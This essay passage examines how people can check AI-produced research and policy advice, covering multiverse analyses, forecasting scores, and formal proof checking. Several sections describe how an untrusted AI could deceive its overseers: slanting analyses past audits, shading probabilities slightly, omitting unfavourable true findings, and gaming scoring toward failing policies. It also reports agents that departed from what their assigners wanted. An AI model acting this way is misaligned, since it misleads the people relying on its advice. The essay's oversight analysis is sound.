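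On three of the other four papers, the systems chose different significance tests. Paper H reported an experiment with random assignment. Anthropic's model chose a test that repeats the random assignment many times on a computer, and no analysis passed. OpenAI's model chose another recognized test, and 38% passed. For the main result of Paper D, the share that passed fell from 78% to zero. A third model judged the tests for four of the papers and twice approved none of them. On the remaining paper, OpenAI's model left out an important adjustment, and its share of supporting analyses was 46% instead of 10%.

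So analysts still disagree, now about what belongs in the multiverse. Gao and Xiao sensibly suggest combining the forks that several models propose. This would help with the forgotten adjustment but not with Paper H, where both models had information about both tests.

### Asking for a particular answer

Analysts who want a certain result have even more freedom. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data. They fixed the estimand in advance but varied the model and the attitude its instructions described. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was probably true. In the most extreme version, they told agents to find the strongest possible support for the hypothesis and not to mention this goal in their reports.

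The agents' conclusions shifted modestly when they expected a result and much more when they were looking for one. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most extreme instructions than under the sceptical ones. An AI auditor that read each agent's full working record rejected 57% of the analyses done under the extreme instructions and 21% of those done under the sceptical ones. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hostile AI would not need such instructions to slant its analyses, and some of those analyses would probably pass the same audit.

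In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage where the slant enters. They used the data from Breznau's study of immigration and support for social policy, and ran two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in two of 20 runs that immigration reduces support. When the researchers asked it to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18, though its estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number of runs reaching that conclusion rose only from three to five.

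Claude Code mostly reached the new verdict by leaving a decision rule out of its plans. With neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained a rule such as "the hypothesis is supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant". With the slanted instructions, eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. An easy partial remedy may be for people to write the rule before the analysis starts and have a program apply it, although they must still decide why the threshold should be four estimates rather than three.

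Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias in their experiment came from interpretation rather than estimation. That may not hold elsewhere, since they tested two agents on one dataset and only one agent changed its verdicts much. In two of Bertran and colleagues' three datasets, agents looking for support also produced stronger statistical results, so a fixed rule for the verdict would not have been enough to remove the bias.

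### Choices missing from the list

A multiverse can include only the forks that somebody has noticed. Researchers often list the forks in advance and classify each analysis by that list. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) instead use AI models to identify the analysts' choices from the code of finished analyses. They tried this on 204 of Bertran's red-card analyses and 19 by the original human teams.

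They found 317 forks. Of the most common choices, 60% had no counterpart in the list that Bertran's group had used. From the written reports alone, the models could recover only about 64% of the AI agents' choices and 53% of the human teams'. Most forks were rare, however. Only 17 were both contested and common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them. The count also depends partly on judgment, since repeated runs on identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks, though the common ones were stable.

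The program that displays these forks is designed to hide which option leads to which result, so readers have to choose the options they find most defensible before they know whether they will like the answer. This is a good safeguard against a reader who wants a particular conclusion, and it leaves the decision about each option to people.

AI analysts can also help expose a selective choice after the fact. Miao, Pritchard and Zou, in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), propose having agents analyse the same data many times, discarding analyses with major errors, and calculating how extreme the published result is among the rest. They found that many highly significant published results were far from typical. An extreme result deserves a closer look, but it may come from a better method that few agents use. For example, only one of the OpenAI agents that studied SPY counted dollars,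 and it would have looked like an outlier.

### What can a multiverse support?

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman urge researchers not to take multiverse analysis too seriously. Gelman helped introduce it in 2016, mainly as a way to criticize a study by showing what else the researchers might have reported. The three think it still works well for that. It can also persuade if nearly all the analyses agree, and Rohrer has used it this way to argue that birth order makes little difference to a range of personality traits. But the three don't think it can answer a research question unless all the analyses target the same estimand.

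The SPY agents' volume estimates show the problem with averaging. A 6.1% rise in dollar volume and a 4.6% fall in share volume average to a rise of about 0.8%, which describes neither measure. Gao and Xiao's system partly addresses this problem because it doesn't count options that would change the estimand. But an agent has to recognize those options, and the two companies' models had some of their lowest agreement on decisions about what to measure.

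Readers tend to assume that a result found in 80% of analyses is 80% likely to be true. Rohrer and colleagues, following an earlier survey, call this mistake the "illusion of probability", and it can arise even when all the analyses share one estimand. Suppose a study has two defensible sets of control variables and only one supports the claim, so half the analyses support it. Adding three slight variations of the favourable set raises the share to 80%, although nobody has learned anything about the world. An untrusted AI could raise a claim's score this way using only valid calculations. Gao and Xiao remove exact duplicates, but they acknowledge that their measure gives near-duplicates full weight.

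People who distrust each other's judgment can also run rival multiverse analyses. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran one on three large datasets and concluded that digital technology has only a small association with teenagers' well-being. Jean Twenge and colleagues objected to some of their choices and ran another on the same data. They focused on girls and social media and found a substantial negative association.

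## Can strategic and policy advice be checked?

A government that read both Orben and Przybylski's results and Twenge's would still have to decide whether to restrict teenagers' use of social media. Suppose an adviser, human or AI, recommends a minimum age of 16. The advice would have at least six parts, each needing a different kind of check. The claims in this table are invented.

| Part of the advice | Example | What people can check | When they get an answer |
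|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 70% of 14-year-olds have an account | Whether surveys and company records agree | Hours or days |
| Causal claims | Heavy use makes girls more anxious | Whether trials and comparisons of similar groups show the effect | Months or years |
| Forecasts | Two years after the change, fewer than 30% will have an account | Whether it happens | Two years |
| Options considered | A minimum age, a night-time curfew or no change | Whether the adviser described each option correctly, but not whether a better one is missing | Never in full |
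| Values | Protecting anxious teenagers matters more than letting the others talk to friends online | Whether the public agrees, through debate and elections | No fixed date, and the answer can change |
| Recommendation | Raise the age to 16 | Whether it follows from the other parts, but not whether another option would have turned out better | Seconds for the first, never for the second |

Some AI systems already break advice into parts in a similar way. *Analytica* (Cheng, Richardson and Chin, 2026) describes one that splits a claim, such as "buying Nvidia shares and holding them for the year is the best strategy", into smaller claims until AI agents can test each against data. It scores each smaller claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true, then combines the scores in a weighted sum. On 736 economic and financial forecasting questions, the best version was right 71% of the time.

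This makes advice easier to inspect, because a user can change one score and see how the answer changes. But a language model chooses the weights. If two claims score 0.9 and 0.3, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a total of 0.72, which favours the investment. Reversing the weights gives 0.48, which doesn't.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are the part of advice with the best-developed test. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.64 and 0.36. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

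The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, so forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it expects a score of 0.21, while one who believes 0.7 but claims to be certain expects 0.30.

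Forecasting scores are comparable only between people who answer the same questions. An adviser who chooses their own questions can get a nearly perfect score by predicting every year that Iceland won't build a nuclear weapon.

### Experts, superforecasters and a 25-year test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader. Their accuracy also fell the further ahead they forecast. The Long Now Foundation gives the popular version of these findings, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables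 in World Politics* that the project didn't show this.

Tetlock later helped run a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournament identified "superforecasters", people who predicted world events much better than others. But most of the team's forecasts covered only the next one to six months (Muehlhauser, 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

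Muehlhauser wanted to know how well people forecast ten or more years ahead, but he could learn little from old forecasts. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and in most cases nobody had recorded what a simple method would have predicted.

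Tetlock and colleagues have since scored some of the 25-year forecasts from the original project. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Specialists were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. Their advantage came mainly from telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. On a second question, about which borders would change, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, too small a difference to mean anything.

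This is some evidence that expertise can help over decades, but it is weak. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they say it is surprising that they found anything worth publishing.

### AI reaches the level of skilled forecasters

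On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the ten best bots by about 20 points a question. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the gap fell to 1.25 points over 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which has the latest results, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring.

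In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

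Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally do better in teams that keep updating. These are fair criticisms of the test, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a reason to defend them. *Not So Fast* also says that Metaculus's professionals had been winning "by a large margin", but that stopped being true in the spring.

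An AI forecaster may be copying the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Each price works as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price, while none did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of comparisons. The test was slightly harsh because it compared the forecasts with a price ten days newer than the one the forecasters were given. Without the price, ForecastBench's own AI runs scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by repeating it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. A government asking about an obscure treaty would often have no market price to give its AI adviser.

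Evidence about longer horizons is much thinner for AI than for people, because no current system existed five years ago, and even the evidence about people doesn't settle much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists about threats to humanity's survival. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic about the long run, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The short-term results give no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

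Forecasters can improve when they get feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which AI researchers and superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. By the second year the researchers had adjusted, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. People who forecast 25 years ahead may get such feedback only once in a career.

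Software can check immediately whether long-range forecasts are consistent. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year, independently of other years, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An adviser who says 1% a year and 10% a century has made a mistake, unless they expect the yearly risk to fall. But an adviser who says 5% a year and 99% a century would pass the check whether or not 5% is close to the true risk.

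### The option nobody took

An excellent forecaster can still give bad advice, because a recommendation depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a government asks two advisers about the risk of a financial crisis. The first says 6% with a proposed reform and 10% without it. The second says 6% either way. If the government adopts the reform, the two advisers will get the same score whether or not a crisis follows. They disagreed only about what would happen without the reform, which nobody will observe.

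Scoring only the option that people choose can even reward bad advice. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of success, policy B has a 10% chance, and the government adopts whichever one its AI adviser rates higher. If the AI reports these chances honestly, the government adopts A, and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If it instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the government adopts B, and the AI's expected score improves to 0.09 because B's failure is easy to predict. Nobody tests the false 5% because A is never adopted. An AI trained only to be accurate could therefore learn to recommend policies that predictably fail.

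Choosing at random now and then would discourage this, as it would with research directions. A city can do that with bus timetables, but no sensible government would decide at random whether to go to war.

People can also estimate the missing outcome by comparing many similar cases. To tell a policy that cuts a risk from 10% to 6% from one that leaves it unchanged, they would need roughly 720 cases with the policy and 720 without it. This calculation allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *n* cases in each group, the usual approximation is

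*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.04² ≈ 720.

The 7.85 comes from the two error rates, and the 0.04 is the difference between the risks. The groups would have 72 and 43 bad outcomes on average.

Hospitals can find enough patients to eventually test advice about a treatment well. But there are only about 200 countries, and few of them face the same strategic decision in similar circumstances. A very large effect would be easier to detect. If a policy cut a risk from 50% to 10%, about 20 cases with the policy and 20 without it would be enough.

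Even a long record of forecasts comes from only one history. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their nuclear forecasts as if events had gone differently. With the same forecasts, the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

### How sure is sure enough?

Even if a government has a probability it trusts, someone must decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argues that scientists can't avoid this kind of decision either. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk?*, sets out the argument in steps:

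1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that its probability is high enough.
3. Deciding what is high enough requires a value judgment.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

The third step depends on how bad each mistake would be. Rudner says people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis does harm *L* and wrongly rejecting it does harm *M*, accepting it has the lower expected harm only when its probability is above *L*/(*L* + *M*). If shipping bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the manufacturer needs to be more than 80% sure the buckles are good before shipping them. If releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the company needs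 to be more than 99.9% sure the drug is safe.

The main reply is that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) gives the example of a batch of vaccine that is probably free of live polio virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. The harm from being wrong depends on how people will use the vaccine, which is not part of the hypothesis. A scientist who "accepts" the hypothesis that the batch is virus-free has made a choice on behalf of users whose needs may differ.

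Rudner anticipated this reply. He says that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which still requires a value judgment. This is the weaker part of his argument, since people can use and score a forecast without treating it as certain. But values can still affect how advisers arrive at the number. Tetlock's forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round a probability down to zero if it was closer to zero than to 10%. Of their answers, 65% were zero. A zero could mean 4% or one in a million, and the difference matters to a reader planning for nuclear war.

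Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good way to organize advice. Elliott (2011) describes a common distinction between using values as a reason to believe a claim, which is usually a mistake, and using them to decide how much evidence to demand. A government could set the threshold for acting before it asks for advice, for example by promising to evacuate a town if the chance of an eruption that month is above 5%. The adviser would then supply only the probability.

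Scoring an adviser's forecasts works less well if the adviser wants to influence the decision. An AI that believes the risk is 6% but doesn't want an evacuation can report 4%. Under the Brier score, this lie worsens its expected score by only 0.02², or 0.0004. Proper scoring rules penalize small lies lightly, and a small lie may be enough to change the decision when the risk is near the threshold for acting.

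### Misleading with true statements

An AI may be able to mislead a reader without lying. Suppose 20 independent findings bear on whether a policy works, and ten of them each double the odds that it does while the other ten each halve them. A reader who starts with even odds and sees all 20 ends with even odds. If the AI shows only the ten favourable findings, and the reader doesn't suspect that others were left out, the reader ends with odds of 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰). Each of those ten findings could be true and come with a valid proof or a reliable source.

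A wary reader who knew that 20 findings existed could treat the ten missing ones as evidence against the policy. If the full list is fixed, software can also check that nothing is missing. For example, a health ministry could require an AI to prove that its report includes every trial in a public register that tested a certain drug on adults. This would protect against selective reporting, though people would still have to decide which trials were relevant.

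No complete list exists of everything that bears on joining an alliance or starting a war. An AI adviser could mention every risk of one option and few risks of another, compare its favourite only with poor alternatives, or leave out the best option. Bob wouldn't trust an AI to choose between two policies, which takes only one bit of output, and a 50-page briefing gives the AI far more room to steer the reader.

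### Guarantees with conditions

Proof can still contribute to advice if people state the conditions under which a plan must work. For example, suppose a city has a full reservoir of 100 units and wants at least 20 units left at all times. An AI proposes a plan that supplies 10 units a month. If at least 4 units flow in every month and no drought lasts longer than 12 months, the reservoir can lose at most 72 units in a drought, which leaves at least 28.

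A checker can confirm that the plan works for every rainfall pattern that meets these conditions, including patterns nobody thought to simulate. If the city's engineers disagree about the climate, they can require a separate proof for each model. They also know to monitor inflow. If it drops to 3 units one month, the guarantee no longer applies, and in a 14-month drought the reservoir could fall to 16 units.

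The engineers must still choose the conditions and decide what else matters. A plan that supplied only 1 unit a month would protect the reservoir even better, but the city would be unliveable. The engineers could rule it out by requiring a minimum supply. The requirements for a good foreign policy are harder to list, partly because other governments will respond to the policy.

Conditional proofs can also help when people disagree about how well a policy would work. If the financial reform costs $1 billion and a crisis would cost $50 billion, the reform saves money on average whenever it cuts the risk of a crisis by more than two percentage points. A checker can confirm this. Ministers who expect reductions of three and five points can then agree that the reform is worth the money. A minister who expects a reduction of one point can accept the proof and still vote against the reform.

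## How much value do the checkable parts recover?

A minister who votes against the reform still gains something from the proof, because she no longer has to worry about the sums. One reply to the objection about judgment is that such gains add up. If an untrusted AI had to prove every calculation and deduction in its work, people would only have to judge the rest, which might be a small part. Three pieces of work in which people have already found the mistakes give some idea of how small that part would be.

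### A spreadsheet about debt

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which politicians in Europe and the United States cited to argue for cutting public spending. The paper grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by each country's public debt relative to its annual output. In years when debt was above 90% of output, growth averaged −0.1%.

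Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, couldn't reproduce this figure from public data, so he obtained the economists' working spreadsheet. In 2013 he, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a correction, *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, which put the average at 2.2%. They found three main causes for the gap:

- **Spreadsheet error:** the formula averaged only 15 of the 20 countries, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
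- **Missing years:** the calculation omitted high-debt years in the late 1940s for Australia, Canada and New Zealand.
- **Weighting:** Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years first and then gave every country equal weight. New Zealand had one high-debt year left, 1951, when its output fell by 7.6%. That year counted as much as 19 British years with average growth of 2.4%.

Somebody had also mistyped New Zealand's figure as −7.9%. Any one of the three main problems would have lowered the average from 2.2% to about 1.9%, but together they lowered it much further. The table fixes the published figure in stages, using the country averages in the correction.

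| Repairs to the published calculation | Average growth when debt is above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | −0.1% |
| Correct the formula and the mistyped figure | 0.3% |
| Correct those and restore the missing years | 1.9% |
| Correct those and weight every year equally | 1.9% |
| Make all the repairs | 2.2% |

A checker could have caught the faulty formula and the typing mistake, which account for 0.4 of the 2.3 points, or about a sixth. It would have needed a specification such as "average all 20 countries". If the economists had used the spreadsheet's own formula as the specification, the checker would have certified −0.1%.

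The missing years and the weighting account for the other 1.9 points. Repairing either one first recovers 1.6 points, and repairing the other then recovers 0.3, so neither has a fixed share.

A rule requiring the use of every year in the data set would have exposed the missing years only if the data set contained them. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but said their data still had gaps when they wrote the paper. They also defended their weighting, and each method has something in its favour. Nineteen British years are not 19 independent pieces of evidence about debt, because one year's growth tends to resemble the next year's. But 1951 was a poor guide to New Zealand, which grew by an average of 2.6% over its five high-debt years.

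Even the corrected average can't show whether debt slows growth. All four years in which American debt was above 90% of GDP came just after the Second World War. The war caused both the debt and the slump that followed when war production ended.

A sixth is a low share, but it leaves out part of what the check achieved. To reproduce a number, Herndon had to go through the whole calculation. That is how he found the missing years and the weighting, which other economists could then argue about. However, the case is famous because the arithmetic was wrong, and in many disputed papers the arithmetic is fine. AI agents reproduced the estimates in the management papers, for example, but several of the conclusions did not hold.

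### Gödel's proof of God's existence

A checker should recover more from an argument that consists almost entirely of deduction. Kurt Gödel left one in a manuscript dated 1970, in which he tried to prove that God exists. He took the idea of a "positive" property as basic and defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property. In a version by the logician Dana Scott, the argument has five axioms:

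1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

These and two definitions imply that a God-like being necessarily exists. *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013) reports that proof assistants confirmed the deduction step by step. Another program, Nitpick, confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent by constructing a small artificial universe in which they all hold.

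*Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) describes how an automatic prover, Leo-II, found that Gödel's original axioms contradict one another. Scott had avoided the problem with a small change he made while copying out Gödel's notes.

The fault lies in Gödel's definition of an "essence". He called a property an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. Scott added that the thing must also have the essence itself. Without that condition, being different from oneself counts as an essence of everything. Nothing can have that property, so it implies every other property, just as all unicorns are blue because there are no unicorns. Gödel also said that a thing exists necessarily only if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. Since nothing can have this one, nothing could exist necessarily. But his axioms make necessary existence a positive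 property and imply that something could have any given positive property, so they also imply that something could exist necessarily.

*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) derived a contradiction from Gödel's original axioms in Lean. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would accept a proof from those axioms that God exists and another that God does not.

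A machine found a fatal flaw in the original version of Gödel's ontological argument, which philosophers had discussed for decades. Checking also showed more exactly which premises matter. For example, the first theorem in Scott's version, which says that for any positive property, something could have it, needs only half of axiom 1. A critic who rejects only the other half still has to accept that theorem.

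But someone who wants to know whether God exists has gained little, because axioms can be consistent and still false, like "Every swan is green." No program can check against the world whether necessary existence is a positive property, and it is not clear what such a check would involve.

Software can still help people judge axioms by working out what else they imply. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel showed in 1987 that Gödel's approach implies that everything true is necessarily true, and theorem provers have confirmed this for Scott's axioms. That would mean that if it rained in Paris this morning, it could not have stayed dry. Most people find this harder to believe than any of the axioms, so it gives them a good reason to reject at least one, though they must decide which one themselves.

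### Nine hundred and forty pages

Alessandro Masullo's claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is the best case for the reply, because the only question was whether a proof worked. Masullo had spent 12 years on it without AI. He planned to spend another year improving the text, but Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released the 940-page draft on the day Alpöge released his proof. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Brian Conrad had been looking closely at the argument for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil asked readers to check and formalize it.

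Within about eight hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems. As 羅 (2026) reports in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯*, the mathematician John Baez noticed that the chapter meant to derive the conclusion was only a placeholder. Masullo himself said the draft was nowhere near ready to submit.

About ninety volunteers and their coding agents then formalized the draft in Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and worked out that Masullo's entire argument depends on a single step equivalent to the hypothesis.

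The number 293 is less informative than it looks because some errors are easy to repair. For example, a formula that holds for every whole number except 0 is false as printed if the author forgot to exclude 0, but anyone can fix it in a few seconds. Persiflage doubted Masullo's claim because of reports about his earlier ones, but still didn't take AI-written lists of "serious" errors at face value, since ChatGPT's output often contains strong objections to mistakes that are easy to fix.

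The equivalent step is much more damaging, because it and the hypothesis imply each other. Proving the step would be as much of an achievement as proving the hypothesis, so Masullo's other pages could at best restate the problem. A restatement can be valuable if it is easier to attack, but that is a judgment about research nobody has done yet. Baez thinks Masullo's route is worth understanding even if it fails.

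Alpöge's proof shows that the hypothesis is true, so the equivalent step is true as well. Somebody could therefore fill Masullo's gap with Alpöge's proof, and the kernel would accept the result, although it would contain no independent proof. Baez found that AI agents assigned to repair Masullo's argument sometimes did something similar, switching to Alpöge's halfway through. This was a valid way to prove the theorem, but the people who assigned the repair wanted to know whether it could be proved using Masullo's ideas. They could forbid the agents to import Alpöge's files, but an agent could still rewrite the same argument under new names, and no checker can test in general whether two proofs use the same idea.

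Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics in his spare time, describes a similar experience in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). He submitted a sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the proof was very unlikely to be right, didn't look for the error, and suggested that Fukui formalize it with the help of AI.

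Lean accepted the cases in which at most two primes of a certain kind divide the entries. The argument for all larger cases relied on showing that certain polynomials were not squares of other polynomials. Fukui had taken this to mean that their values were never square numbers, which doesn't follow. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, at *t* = 0. To continue, Fukui had to write the missing claim as a separate hypothesis, and then saw that the paper contained no proof of it.

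The reviewer and Persiflage made sensible forecasts from the record of similar claims, which took little effort. Formalization took far more work but located the gap, so anyone who wants to continue Fukui's work can start from one hypothesis instead of sixty pages. The checkable part recovered nearly all the value on the question of whether the draft was a proof. But somebody first had to decide that the draft deserved the effort. Fukui leaves open whether dozens of people would have run the checks on Alpöge's files so quickly if an unknown author had released them.

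Fukui lists five things that journals expect of a referee: judging whether the argument is correct, whether the theorem means what the paper claims, whether it matters, and whether others can understand it, and indirectly helping to decide who gets the credit. A proof checker does the first and part of the second. The five tasks are not equally valuable, so we can't work out how much of a referee's work a checker replaces by counting them.

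### If proving were free

One way to estimate the benefit is by the time it would save. Suppose proving takes a share *p* of the working time in some field, and that time drops to zero. The same work then takes 1 − *p* of the time it took before, so it goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If proving instead becomes *s* times as fast, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

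| Share of time spent proving | Speed-up if proving is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if proving is free |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

In a field where proving takes 30% of the time, an infinitely fast prover would only shorten ten years of work to seven. Where proving takes 90% of the time, it would shorten them to one. The argument that checkable parts recover much of the value is therefore strong for some kinds of mathematics and weak for a policy institute.

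The same formula applies to checking, which is usually a smaller share of the work than proving. Shepherd (2026) summarizes OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes equations in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proposed solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17 hours. Instant formalization and verification would have made the project only 1.19 times as fast (105/88).

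The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but it can grow or shrink. Suppose proving takes half of a team's time. If proving took no time, the formula predicts that the team would work twice as fast. But if the team then had so many proofs to read that its other work grew by 60%, the speed-up would be only 1.25. The other work could also shrink, because a team that learns in an hour that a lemma is false, instead of after six months, wastes less time building on it. If that halved the other work, the speed-up would be 4.

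### Soundness times direction

Time saved is a poor measure if the work was not worth doing. A second simple model gives a piece of research two scores from 0 to 1. Soundness is how far we can rely on its reasoning, and direction is how much the research would be worth if it were sound. The worth of the research is the product of the two scores.

If soundness is 0.9 and direction is 0.3, the work has a value of 0.27. Perfect checking raises soundness to 1.0 and the value to 0.30, a gain of 11%. Raising direction from 0.3 to 0.4 without checking would give 0.36, a gain of 33%. For researchers who make few mistakes, choosing better problems adds more value than removing their remaining errors.

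Checking adds more value if people have little reason to trust the reasoning in the first place. With soundness at 0.2, the same work is worth 0.06, and checking makes it five times as valuable. Advocates of proof checking have something closer to this case in mind, since a hostile AI might fill its work with subtle errors. But a hostile AI could also choose the direction, and if it picks one worth nothing, the product is zero even with perfect soundness.

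Multiplying the two scores also misdescribes some kinds of work. If a direction is harmful, as with a program for breaking into hospitals, sound work does more harm than unsound work. But unsound work can be very valuable in a good direction. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, but he and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later using most of the same ideas. The two scores are also not independent, because checking can improve the direction. Through checking, Fukui learned which claim to work on, and philosophers learned that Scott's axioms have a consequence few of them can accept.

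### When people can try everything

Both models are most misleading when easy checking lets people try many more directions. Suppose a team can't tell which of its ideas will work, and each has a 5% chance. If it can try only one, good judgment matters a lot. If it can try 20, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 60 ideas, it is about 95%. A checker then makes up for poor judgment by picking out the successes.

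Something like this has already happened in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and claimed full or partial solutions to 372. Nobody had to predict which ones the model could handle. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

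Formalization has also become practical on this scale. Anthropic reports that Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where anyone can propose something to formalize and AI agents contribute the proofs, building on one another's results. A future author in Fukui's position may not need to find dozens of volunteers.

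People still have to read the statements. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In papers without code, the mathematics itself may be wrong, and Xena notes that OpenAI has retracted three of them because of a sign error.

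OpenAI's release is strong evidence that volume can replace judgment about which problems are tractable. It is weaker evidence that volume can replace judgment about which problems are important, because mathematicians had posed these problems over many decades and had already decided that the answers would be interesting.

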